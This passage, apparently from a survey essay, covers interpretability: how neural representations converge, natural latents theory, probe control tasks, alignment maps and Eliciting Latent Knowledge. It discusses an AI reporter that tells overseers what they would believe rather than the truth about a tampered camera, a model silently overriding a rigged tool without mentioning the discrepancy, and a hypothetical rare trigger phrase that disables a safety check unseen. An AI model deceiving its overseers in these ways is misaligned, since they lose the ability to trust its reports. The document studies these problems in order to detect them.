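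They also tested 55 language models to see whether the trend with capability had continued. Recent models didn't score as highly on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge as the earlier trend predicted. But Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suspect that this is partly because of the captions. They found that language models' general knowledge correlated with their agreement with a vision model at 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on detailed captions written by people. Shortening the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so clean captions seem to matter more than long ones. Skill at mathematics did not correlate significantly with agreement.

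This restores support for the trend but not for the strong version of the hypothesis. Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which Koepke and colleagues consider a coarse measure. Even with good captions, agreement between vision and language models was only a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same kind.

The result also depends on the measure and the examples. Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that correcting for network size removes most of the evidence that the networks' overall geometry converges, but leaves their agreement about which examples are neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that researchers must define what two models share by the whole set of comparisons they pass. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) shows that researchers can raise or lower the agreement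 between vision and language models by choosing particular images.

The agreement seems to depend on meaning. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the agreement collapses when the researchers remove objects or change who is doing what, but hardly changes when they edit only an image's appearance. A decoder could therefore use one network to find roughly where another represents animals or vehicles, but would need other evidence to read the details.

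### Why one of the codes has to be readable

If vec2vec worked perfectly on two networks that nobody could read, it might show that direction 12 in one matches direction 40 in the other, but not whether either direction stands for temperature. Similarly, every entry in a dictionary between two undeciphered languages could be correct without anybody knowing what any of the words mean.

Jha and colleagues used vec2vec to translate vectors from an unknown embedding model's code into that of a known model. They could extract information from the translated vectors because they could run the known model on any text and so get as many examples of its code as they needed. They also had a tool that reconstructs text from embeddings. For some pairs of models, it recovered information about up to 80 percent of a sample of 50 emails from the energy company Enron, as judged by GPT-4o.

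The readable side can be a known language instead of another network. In 2023, Goldwasser and colleagues developed a theory of translation without paired texts, motivated by animal communication. Their translator starts with a rough estimate of which messages are plausible in the known language. Wrong translations tend to produce nonsense, so with enough messages the translator can rule them out. They proved for two simplified models of language that errors become rarer as the unknown language gets more complex and as the two languages have more in common.

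This is how a codebreaker recognises the right key, and it's fairly encouraging for language models, whose codes are complex and come from training on human text. But the theory assumes that someone can judge which messages are plausible. A model might represent something true that people would find implausible, or something false that sounds reasonable. As with natural language autoencoders, a translation could pass the plausibility test and still be wrong.

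### Building a world model in a readable language

Ruthenis now proposes to avoid the problem by designing a process that produces a world model in a symbolic language from the start. In his *Research Agenda* of September 2025, he writes that neural networks may contain neat structures but that we lack the "key" for deciphering them. Reading a symbolic world model would still be hard, like understanding a huge codebase while learning new physics from a textbook, but it wouldn't require solving an unknown code first.

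People can keep only a few things in mind at once, yet they understand economies and living bodies by breaking them into parts and then describing the whole in terms of those parts. Ruthenis takes this as evidence that the world can be described in steps that are each simple once you know the earlier ones. He also thinks the shortest complete description of the world would have this structure, because it would state information only once even when it applies to many things. He concludes that a sufficiently good compression program would find this structure.

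A compression program could still write its results in a code that nobody can read. Ruthenis's solution is to measure the length of the description in a language people already understand, such as Python.

Suppose we want to compress a million Othello games of 60 moves each. Recording each move as one of 60 squares takes about 5.9 bits. A program that defines the board and the rules can instead record which of the legal moves the player chose, which takes 3 bits if there are eight. Over 60 million moves, this saves more than 170 million bits, while the rules fit into a few pages of Python. The shortest program would therefore probably contain the board and the rules, and a programmer could find them there.

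If Python is a poor language for describing the world, the program could save space by defining a better one. That language could be as strange to us as a neural network's code. But the program has to include the definition, which adds to its length. A neural network would be a long definition because every weight would have to be written out. Ruthenis expects the shortest definition to build the language from Python in a chain of simple steps that a reader could follow.

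This argument is weaker than it looks. The shortest version of a program is often hard to read, and Ruthenis himself expects some "code-golfing", which means shortening code even when that makes it less clear. Human understanding isn't completely symbolic. People can recognise a face without being able to explain how, and Ruthenis partly acknowledges this when he says that some of our concepts may be accessible only to intuition. If much of the world is like this, the shortest description of it could be a long table of numbers.

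No general method can find the shortest program for any given data, so the process would need to approximate it well. Earlier attempts to learn symbolic models directly mostly failed, and Ruthenis agrees that searching through symbolic structures is a bad way to learn. He wants only the output to be symbolic, and does not specify how the process would produce it. He points out that translating a program between two general-purpose programming languages lengthens it by at most a fixed amount, the length of an interpreter. But this does not limit how long the program takes to find.

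### The unsolved parts of Ruthenis's plan

Ruthenis divides the task into three problems. One of them, *abstraction-learning*, is to find the higher-level thing behind many low-level measurements, such as a cell behind its molecules. He would separate the information in the measurements into what several of them share, what only one contains, and what appears only in combination. Two thermometers in a room, for example, share the room's temperature, but each has its own error. When two switches control the same lamp, neither switch alone shows whether the lamp is on, but both together do. He considers the theory for this part well developed.

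Ruthenis calls the next problem *truesight*. The same thing can appear in different measurements at different times. In Conway's Game of Life, a pattern called a glider moves across the grid, so no fixed set of cells always contains it. The process has to recognise the glider wherever it appears. He thinks he understands this problem but hasn't formalised it.

The last problem is *dataset assembly*. The process needs many examples of gliders to learn what a glider is, but it has to recognise gliders already to collect those examples. Ruthenis has only preliminary ideas about how to solve this. He still estimated that a small group could complete the research in three to five years, and thought that less than a decade was definitely realistic. He also acknowledges that any process powerful enough to produce such a model could itself be dangerous.

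One critic objected that the real obstacle is labour. Companies can improve ordinary neural networks by adding computing power, whereas a readable alternative would need a great deal of human work. Ruthenis replied that general-purpose methods would do everything except the final reading, and that readers could go straight to the parts they needed. The critic doubted that anyone could automate the other steps without first automating AI research as a whole. In the critic's view, the plan might be useful to AIs doing research at that point, but it wouldn't be a good use of human researchers' time now.

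The objection seems strong as long as nobody knows how to assemble the dataset, because people can't automate a step they don't know how to do. Ruthenis also argued that language models have already learned most of the necessary structure, and that translating it into a programming language would add only a roughly fixed amount of computation. But that translation is whole-model decoding, so this reply faces the same problem of recovering a code without a key.

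Other proposals rely more on human help. A reader of Ruthenis's 2023 post suggested training AI systems to help people build an understandable world model, then discarding those systems. A new AI would then learn to act with the finished model as its only source of data about the world.

Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, have a more limited plan for robots and self-driving cars. An engineer decides in advance which parts of the model represent physical quantities such as position and speed, and trains these parts with whatever labels are available, including rough ones such as a range of possible positions. The engineer can also require the representation to change in a known way when the input does:

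enc(f(x)) = g(enc(x))

Here enc turns an image x into the model's internal state, f changes the image, and g is the matching change to the state. If f moves a car one metre to the left, g should reduce the car's stored position by one metre and leave its stored colour unchanged.

This avoids the rotation problem because people choose the axes and supply examples of what they mean. It works much better for a car, whose position and speed are easy to list, than for a model of everything in a library. In their self-driving car example, Peper and colleagues still use the ordinary, uninterpretable approach for a separate part that covers other relevant features of the surroundings.

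## Whether the decoded concepts would be ones people have

An engineer who builds a car's world model around position and speed knows in advance what those variables mean. When a network learns from raw data, nobody chooses the variables. Someone could work out the network's whole format and still find entries that don't match any concept people have a word for. The weather archive might have a third field that predicts the next day's temperature very well but isn't pressure, humidity or anything else in a textbook.

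A mind or model's *ontology* is the set of concepts into which it divides the world. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous, which is that two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different ontologies. Good predictions therefore can't show that a network's concepts are ours. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies this problem to neural networks, but adds that current interpretability results suggest their ontologies aren't completely different from ours.

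### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Ruthenis's plan relies on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the claim that different minds modelling the same world converge on largely the same high-level concepts. On this view, a good concept summarises something real, such as the temperature of a gas, so any efficient model of the world will tend to include it.

The hypothesis allows for a network to have some unfamiliar concepts. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* predicts familiar concepts only for subjects that people already understand. For new subjects, it predicts concepts that people would eventually have reached themselves. A reader of the decoded model might have to learn some of its concepts, as physics students learn about entropy.

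Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. A child who hears "dog" while looking at a dog could take the word to mean dogs, brown things or the animal's left half, so the child must already favour some meanings over others. This is good evidence that people share concepts, but weaker evidence that machines share them, because children and adults have the same kind of brain.

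### Two conditions for a shared concept

Wentworth and Lorell state the idea most precisely. A *latent variable* is one that is not observed directly but that a model uses to explain observations. Let X₁ and X₂ be observations of two distant parts of a gas, and let Λ be a latent variable. Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions.

The first is *mediation*, which means that Λ explains everything the observations have to do with each other:

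P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. The other condition is *redundancy*, which means that either observation is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions. We would measure almost the same temperature in each part of the gas, and once we know it, knowing how the molecules in one part move is practically no help in predicting how those in the other move.

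*Natural Latents: The Concepts* applies the conditions to dogs. Two random groups of 1,000 dogs give similar estimates of the general properties of dogs. Someone who already knows those properties learns little about one group by studying the other. The properties are therefore approximately a natural latent.

### When one concept is a function of another

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

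If Alice's latent is natural, it equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if they are constant, so Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's.

Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since once we know X₁, we can't learn anything more from it about X₂. He could also use X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so Alice and Bob have the same concept even if they write it differently.

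The theorem also has an approximate version. If Λ roughly satisfies mediation and Λ′ roughly satisfies redundancy, then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂

Here H(Λ′ | Λ) is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains for someone who knows Λ, ε₁ is the error in mediation, and ε₂ is the error in redundancy. All three are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the temperature will be easy to decode from Bob's model. Bob can use the raw data X₁ as his latent, so the temperature may still have to be calculated from that data, and the theorem puts no limit on how hard that is. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that many systems will represent natural latents explicitly, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation and so suits a system that can pass on only a little information. Their argument seems plausible, but it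 isn't part of the proof.

Alice and Bob must also make the same predictions, but the most interesting AI systems would predict some things much better than people do. In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, a commenter noted that people often care about things that ordinary sensor readings don't determine. Whether an apology is sincere may be an example.

### Two batches of coin flips

Suppose a coin's bias, its chance of landing heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Someone flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because anyone who already knows the bias is 60 percent learns nothing more about the second batch from the first. It also roughly satisfies redundancy, because either batch gives an estimate of the bias with a typical error of about 1.5 percentage points, so two people who each saw a different batch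 would closely agree on the bias.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a coarser variable, whether most flips in the first batch were heads. Someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this on average, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. The theorem then gives a limit of 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. So any modeller's latent that makes the two batches independent, however strange, almost always reveals which side came up more often in the first batch.

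But neither variable fully meets both conditions. "Mostly heads" leaves much of the connection between the batches unexplained, since the coin could land heads 55 percent or 95 percent of the time. The exact bias explains the whole connection, but one batch isn't enough to determine it. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) shows that longer batches don't remove this problem. Adding the second batch always doubles the data, which halves the variance of the estimate and adds half a bit of information about the bias, whether the batches have a thousand flips or a million.

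The same post derives a rule that connects the two kinds of error for any pair of observations:

r₁ + r₂ = C − S + m

Here r₁ and r₂ are the information about the concept that each observation lacks and the other supplies. C is the information that the concept carries about both observations together, S is the information that the observations share, and m is the part of S that the concept leaves unexplained. For the two batches, S is about 3.88 bits, and the rule gives these values:

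| Concept | C | m | r₁ + r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bias | 4.88 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Majority in the first batch | 1.00 | 2.94 | 0.06 |

A concept that both observers can read easily therefore explains less than one that is harder to read, so two minds may have to compromise between ease of reading and full explanation. For pairs of closely matching measurements that follow a bell curve, the best compromise leaves about a fifth of a bit of each error, which is tiny for a concept as rich as "dog". But according to the post, two observers whose views overlap only slightly may have no shared concept worth using, which matters if an AI's data are very different from human experience.

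### Noise and tiny doubts

Exact natural latents are rare, so practical uses have to rely on approximate ones. In an example from *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026), Alice sees the result of a fair coin flip and Bob sees a copy. If the copy is perfect, the result is an exact natural latent. But if there is a 1 percent chance that Bob sees an unrelated flip instead, every combination of what Alice and Bob see is possible, and only a constant is certain to come out the same for both. No exact natural latent exists in that case, even though they still share 0.955 bits of information.

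A more serious failure occurs when two modellers make only approximately the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that takes in a million random bits and outputs another million. Alice is almost sure that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost sure that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a chance of 1 in 2⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion.

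Alice's natural latent is the whole message, while Bob's is empty, because he thinks there is no connection to explain. Their latents differ by a million bits, but by the usual measure their predictions are only about 50 bits apart. This is because Bob will consider the two theories equally likely if the first 50 bits of output match the input.

The post partly fixes the problem by constructing the latents differently. Alice and Bob then agree to within about 100 bits on what each possible value would imply, though they still disagree about which values to expect. A more general result bounds the disagreement for any two sets of predictions, but the bound loosens as the number of observations grows.

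One commenter doubted that this needed repairing, because perhaps concepts should sometimes change a lot after a little evidence. For example, a short paper with one decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists divide up the brain. This seems right, but it makes an AI's concepts harder to recognise. An AI that had seen a decisive result that people hadn't might organise a whole subject differently, and it could be correct.

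Wentworth and Lorell want to extend the theory to latents that include some randomness. They believed they had proved that whenever such a latent is approximately natural, a version without randomness exists too, but an update to their post on *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in the proof.

### Several ways to sort the same people

Even if concepts reflect real patterns, the same things can follow several patterns at once. Ruthenis gives the example of sorting everyone on Earth. Someone who starts with ethnicity will form concepts that are very informative about appearance. Starting with occupations gives concepts such as "mathematician", which are more informative about interests and skills, and starting with political movements gives concepts about beliefs. All of these concepts are useful, but nobody could work out the concept of a mathematician from a list of ethnic groups.

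Ruthenis considers this "not exactly a problem", because each of these groupings reflects a real regularity. The commenter who warned that a model might hold several rough matches for one human concept disagreed. Training might also leave out some groupings, so anyone looking for good targets in a finished model would have to consider how it was trained.

Ruthenis agreed that an AI would learn only the levels of abstraction it had a use for. But he replied that a continuous range of versions would mean the hypothesis had failed, and his post assumes that it holds. The disagreement is therefore about whether networks in fact have a few distinct versions of a concept such as "person" or a continuous range. People could compare a few versions and choose one, but a continuous range would leave them with no obvious choice.

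In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (2025), Ruthenis describes how one model could hold overlapping groupings. In one example, six people live in a city. Three of them work at the same company and three belong to a political movement, with one person in both groups. The proposed method extracts the information that each set of people shares and stores it once, so the person in both groups inherits it from both, and neither grouping has to come first.

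This removes the overlap but makes the stored pieces harder to recognise. If a toy shop's records store everything common to products in one place, the next piece down holds only what must be added to "product" to get "toy". Ruthenis compares such pieces to correction terms, which may mean nothing without the thing they correct. Someone who decoded that piece alone might mistake it for an alien concept, although combining it with "product" would give the ordinary concept "toy".

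The method also depends on measuring how much information several things share, and researchers haven't agreed on how to do this. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) shows that measures built on two classical definitions of common information can't always divide the total into nonnegative parts. Shared information alone also can't account for every concept. You can't tell from any single atom of a dog what animal it belongs to, so "dog" must partly depend on how the atoms are arranged.

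Another commenter on Ruthenis's 2023 post listed three things that must all be true before people can understand a concept in an AI:

- a natural abstraction exists for it
- the AI has learned that abstraction faithfully, without settling for a cruder version
- people are capable of understanding it

The commenter thought this reasonably likely for trees and dogs. Others doubted it would hold for anything as complicated as human values. Ruthenis replied that even complicated concepts can be convergent if a capable system needs them to make predictions, as it would need concepts from human psychology.

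On the last condition, the chain of simple steps in his *Research Agenda* may help people learn foreign concepts from a model designed to be readable, but an ordinary network doesn't provide those steps in order. The middle condition may be the hardest to meet. The transformer that predicted planets' positions almost perfectly showed no sign of using Newton's law, although gravity is one of the most natural concepts in physics.

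### Details that the model never stores

Even familiar concepts would not give a complete picture of the world, because a lazy world model leaves out most details until a task requires them. Ruthenis describes how people fill in these details. We predict how a stranger will behave by taking a general idea of people and adjusting it for what we know about this one. We predict how a market will react to an unusual event by imagining a few typical traders and working out what they would do together.

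The level of detail we need can also change partway through. In the Game of Life, we can follow a glider across empty space as a single object moving in a straight line. When it approaches other live cells, we have to think about the individual cells that make it up.

If a system produces its picture of the world by running simulations with stored concepts, decoding those concepts wouldn't reveal the results of simulations it hasn't run. A simulation might also combine familiar concepts into temporary ones that have no name. "Decoding the whole model" could then only mean decoding what the system uses to produce the picture, which is much smaller than the picture itself.

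### Comparing a network's categories with people's

Most interpretability tools are poorly suited to finding unfamiliar concepts. A probe needs a label somebody has already thought of, and the Jacobian lens can return only words from the model's vocabulary. Such tools can show that a network has a human concept, but not how many unfamiliar ones it has.

*Asking without Telling* (2020) used a method that avoids this problem. The researchers trained a probe to answer a yes-or-no question by first sorting each example into one of several groups. They didn't specify what the groups should be, so they could compare the ones the probe formed with human categories. They found stable groups in both BERT and ELMo, two early language models. Some matched existing categories, such as whether a name refers to a person. Others reflected distinctions that the standard labels didn't include, such as between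 large and small numbers.

Results from 2025 and 2026 are also mixed. The J-space swaps suggest that Claude's concept of a country works much like people's, but they provide no such evidence for numbers. The Othello networks group boards by their legal moves, which suits predicting moves but isn't how players usually describe a position.

Some unexpected concepts were easy to understand, such as the curve for scientific uncertainty that Bhalla and colleagues found. Ruthenis's version of the hypothesis predicts this, but we would see the same thing if networks were full of concepts that nobody could understand, because researchers can describe only the ones that make sense to them.

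*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* suggests a test that might not depend on recognising concepts. The underlying theory predicts that as two observers' views overlap less, the concept they share loses whole features one at a time, such as colour and then shape, instead of gradually becoming vaguer. Researchers could look for this pattern in the representations that neural networks learn.

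## How a decoding could be checked

A decoder can return familiar concepts in good English and still be wrong. Suppose the stranger with the weather archive has mixed up station 17, at the airport, with station 18, at a nearby harbour. The stranger would then decode record 1752 as "12 degrees at the harbour", although the reading came from the airport. Every record would still produce a sensible sentence, so the sentences alone would not reveal the mistake.

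### What each check would miss

The weakest check is reconstruction, which turns the decoded contents back into numbers and compares them with the originals. It would expose a decoder that ignored the temperature, because the records can't be rebuilt without it. But it would not detect the mix-up between stations, because the same wrong table, used in reverse, turns "harbour" back into 17. For the same reason, a natural language autoencoder can reconstruct activations well from false descriptions.

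Using a decoding to predict the network's behaviour is a stronger check. If a weather service sends a frost warning to any site below zero, a stranger who has mistaken the airport's temperature for the harbour's will expect a warning at the harbour and see it go to the airport. However, a decoder can predict the right behaviour and still be wrong about how the network produces it.

A decoding can predict every output of a network and still be wrong about how the network computes them. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1 (programmers call this XOR). It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check for two cases, A without B and B without A. Both methods give the same output for every input.

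An intervention can help tell the methods apart. Suppose a decoder labels one neuron "both inputs are 1". When both inputs are 1, the network outputs 0. If we then give this neuron the activation it has when only A is 1, the output should change to 1.

An intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' singing immediately, but the singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits, which makes the region look more essential than it is. In language models, removing attention heads can make them look less essential than they are, because later components can partly compensate.

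The strongest of these checks is to test the decoder on combinations that researchers withheld while building it, as McCoy and colleagues did with words in unfamiliar positions. A decoder that has memorised each combination separately will fail. But the check covers only the kinds of content that researchers thought to include, so a decoder could pass it for countries and still be wrong about numbers.

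### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe can be accurate because the network represents a property or because the probe itself has learned to work it out. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to distinguish these cases. The researchers trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the early language model ELMo. They also created a *control task* by randomly giving each word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. There was no reason for ELMo to represent these tags, so the probe had to memorise them.

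The difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task is its *selectivity*:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large nonlinear probe can learn nearly any tags, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer seems best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps probes memorise.

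This is also a weakness of control tasks. A random tag depends only on the word, so a network that represents words clearly gives the probe much of what it needs to learn the tags. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the method that scored as the least selective was the one that, by another test, depended least on the probe's own learning.

Researchers still use control tasks, sometimes adapted to the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Patching in early states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes beat their controls,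 by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that interventions can fail in the same way, even though they test what the network does with its activations.

In one of their experiments, a language model had to continue "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right answer is "Juana". The researchers proposed an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or, as here, ABBA. If they replace this variable with its value from an ABAB sentence, the answer should change to "Kristi".

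To make the change, they need an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns activations into a form where the variable has its own place. They train the map until interventions have the effects that the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that a perfect map exists for any algorithm that solves the task, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts of finite length can
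- every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart
- at every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps
- the network solves the task

A sufficiently complicated map between activations and variables can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activations, calculates the variable, and produces new activations that lead to the required output. The map itself then carries out the algorithm, while the network may do something entirely different.

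In practice, nonlinear maps worked even on networks that couldn't do the task. The researchers tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. Even before training, when their weights were random, models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly under a nonlinear map. The largest model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map had near-perfect results throughout the model's training. A linear map's success followed the model's own performance more closely.

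A linear decoder can miss information that the network stores nonlinearly. A more flexible decoder might find that information, but it might also output information that the network doesn't contain. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complicated a map should be. Their intuition favours linear maps here, but they say they can't justify it formally, and even linear maps sometimes did better than the model itself.

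Testing the learned map on kinds of input withheld from its training helps more. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn one that works on new inputs. The learned map worked on new sentences with names it had been trained on, but failed when the names were also new, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem.

### Several explanations for the same network

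Even with simple maps, several incompatible decodings can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough that they could search through its possible explanations.

The researchers found 85 *circuits*, or parts of the network, that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical operations such as AND and OR, or about 45,500 in total. The researchers also started from two particular algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where interventions had the same effects as in the algorithms. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

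When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one interpretation, and choosing the simplest did not leave a single answer either.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not carry over to language models. They also found that when a network had to learn several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four operations. This is encouraging for whole-model decoding, because a code for a whole world model has to account for many abilities together, which might rule out far more alternatives than explaining one ability does.

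Which explanation is right may not matter to people who only want to predict or steer the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Two explanations of an AI system, however, might agree on every tested case and disagree about a new one. An auditor would then need to know which to trust.

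Agreement between different methods can narrow the choice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Their natural language autoencoder suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on that instead of the tool. A separate method, which traces the influence of sparse autoencoder features, also found that the model had calculated the answer early and gave it more weight than the tool's output. The two results together are better evidence than either alone, although both methods could make the same mistake.

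### Interpretable features in random networks

Another useful check is to run the whole method on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with sparse autoencoders. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained autoencoders on the activations, and had a language model label the features. The language model then used each label to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the feature.

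For the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores were similar whether the weights were trained or random. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. In a separate control, the researchers kept the trained weights but replaced every input word with fresh noise, and the labels did little better than guessing. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in small models, which agrees with an earlier finding that such scores distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

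The labels for random networks may have been accurate, because a random network still passes on information about which word it received, and a feature can respond to that word. Most features in the random networks responded to only one word or a few. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing against random networks and measuring how abstract the features are. Without these checks, a decoder could get a high score just for finding words in the input.

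Hu and colleagues argue that interpretability needs a more explicit logic for moving from results like these to claims about how a network works. They want researchers to ask separately:

- whether the result depends on how they measured it
- whether a neuron, a feature or a larger pattern is the right thing to study
- whether the network uses the information they found
- what operation each part performs
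- how the parts depend on each other
- what stays the same in other networks or under other conditions

Their paper argues for this procedure but doesn't test whether following it leads to better explanations. It still helps show what a result leaves open. The last question is especially important for decoding a whole model. Hu and colleagues cite work in which separately trained sparse autoencoders found different individual features but the same larger subspaces. If this is common, a network's format may be easier to establish than a definitive list of its features.

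### Reporting what a person would believe

All these checks are harder to use when the network represents something that people can't verify. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. But the video could look good because someone has tampered with the camera.

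To predict the video correctly, the AI has to represent the tampering somehow. The researchers therefore want to train a *reporter* that uses the AI's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the training answers in cases they can understand.

A reporter could learn to do this in two ways. A *direct translator* reports what the AI represents about the diamond. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the video. Their answers might look like this:

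| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and clumsily covers the camera | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows a perfect fake image | Stolen | Safe |

People can provide reliable training answers only for the first three cases. Both reporters get all of these right, however many examples there are, so their training loss is identical. Testing on withheld examples doesn't distinguish the reporters either, because people need to know the right answers to those as well.

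Mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and get 20 wrong. A perfect direct translator would not match those 20 labels, but a perfect human simulator would match all 10,000, so training would favour the simulator.

One remedy is to install more cameras and have people watch more carefully. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible, but that it could fail against sophisticated plans and would leave the AI searching for ways to fool the sensors. They also consider richer training data, chosen so that the two reporters would give different answers. Another option they consider is *regularization*, which changes training to favour the direct translator even when both reporters give the same answers. They argue that none of the versions they examined is enough.

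They reject a strategy if they can describe one plausible case where it fails, so a strategy they reject might still work on most real systems. They thought that many approaches remained unexplored and hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. Some years after the report, EleutherAI wrote on its project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that there was still no surefire way to find out what trained models believe.

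The report's hardest case is an AI whose concepts differ from ours. A person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag", while the AI might record what is at every point in space. The translator would have to check each point and convert the result into the person's categories. ARC, the research organisation behind the report, said in announcing it that the core difficulty is this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a person's. Whole-model decoding would face the same difficulty, because finding the layout of the AI's code wouldn't be enough to translate its concepts into ours.

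Interventions offer a partial test. Making a prompt more realistic can't distinguish the two reporters, because a person reading it would also become less suspicious. Steering the activations can be more informative, because it changes the model's state without changing the text. One such experiment is part of the evidence that natural language autoencoders detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested, and the descriptions changed as expected. But the experiment used a concept that people already understand, so its success doesn't guarantee that the method works for concepts people lack.

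### What a correct decoder can leave out

A decoding is *correct* if its statements are true and *complete* if it leaves out nothing important. A decoder that reports only which language a text is in can be correct and still leave out almost everything else. Checking whether its statements are true won't reveal these omissions.

The fraction of variance explained seems to measure completeness, but it can hide rare facts. Suppose that a certain phrase makes a network switch off a safety check, and that the phrase appears in one input in a million. When it does, it changes the activations by a vector of length 1. Let the average squared distance of the activations from their mean also be 1. The rare change then contributes about

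0.000001 × 1² = 0.000001

of the variance, or 0.0001 percent. If a decoder explains 80 percent of the variance without representing the phrase, adding a perfect representation of it raises the figure to only 80.0001 percent. Even a decoder that explains 99.99 percent could leave it out. Making the change ten times as large would raise its share to just 0.01 percent.

Including such a fact barely lowers a decoder's training error. The phrase would appear about 8,000 times in 8 billion training examples, which is enough to learn from, but a small improvement to a common feature can lower the average error more. Reducing the squared error by 0.01 on one input in a thousand lowers the average by 0.00001, ten times as much as representing the rare change perfectly.

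Random testing is also likely to miss it. The chance of seeing the phrase at least once in n inputs is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

which is about 10 percent for 100,000 inputs. It takes about 3 million inputs to reach 95 percent. A system that answers 10 million requests a day would meet the phrase about ten times a day.

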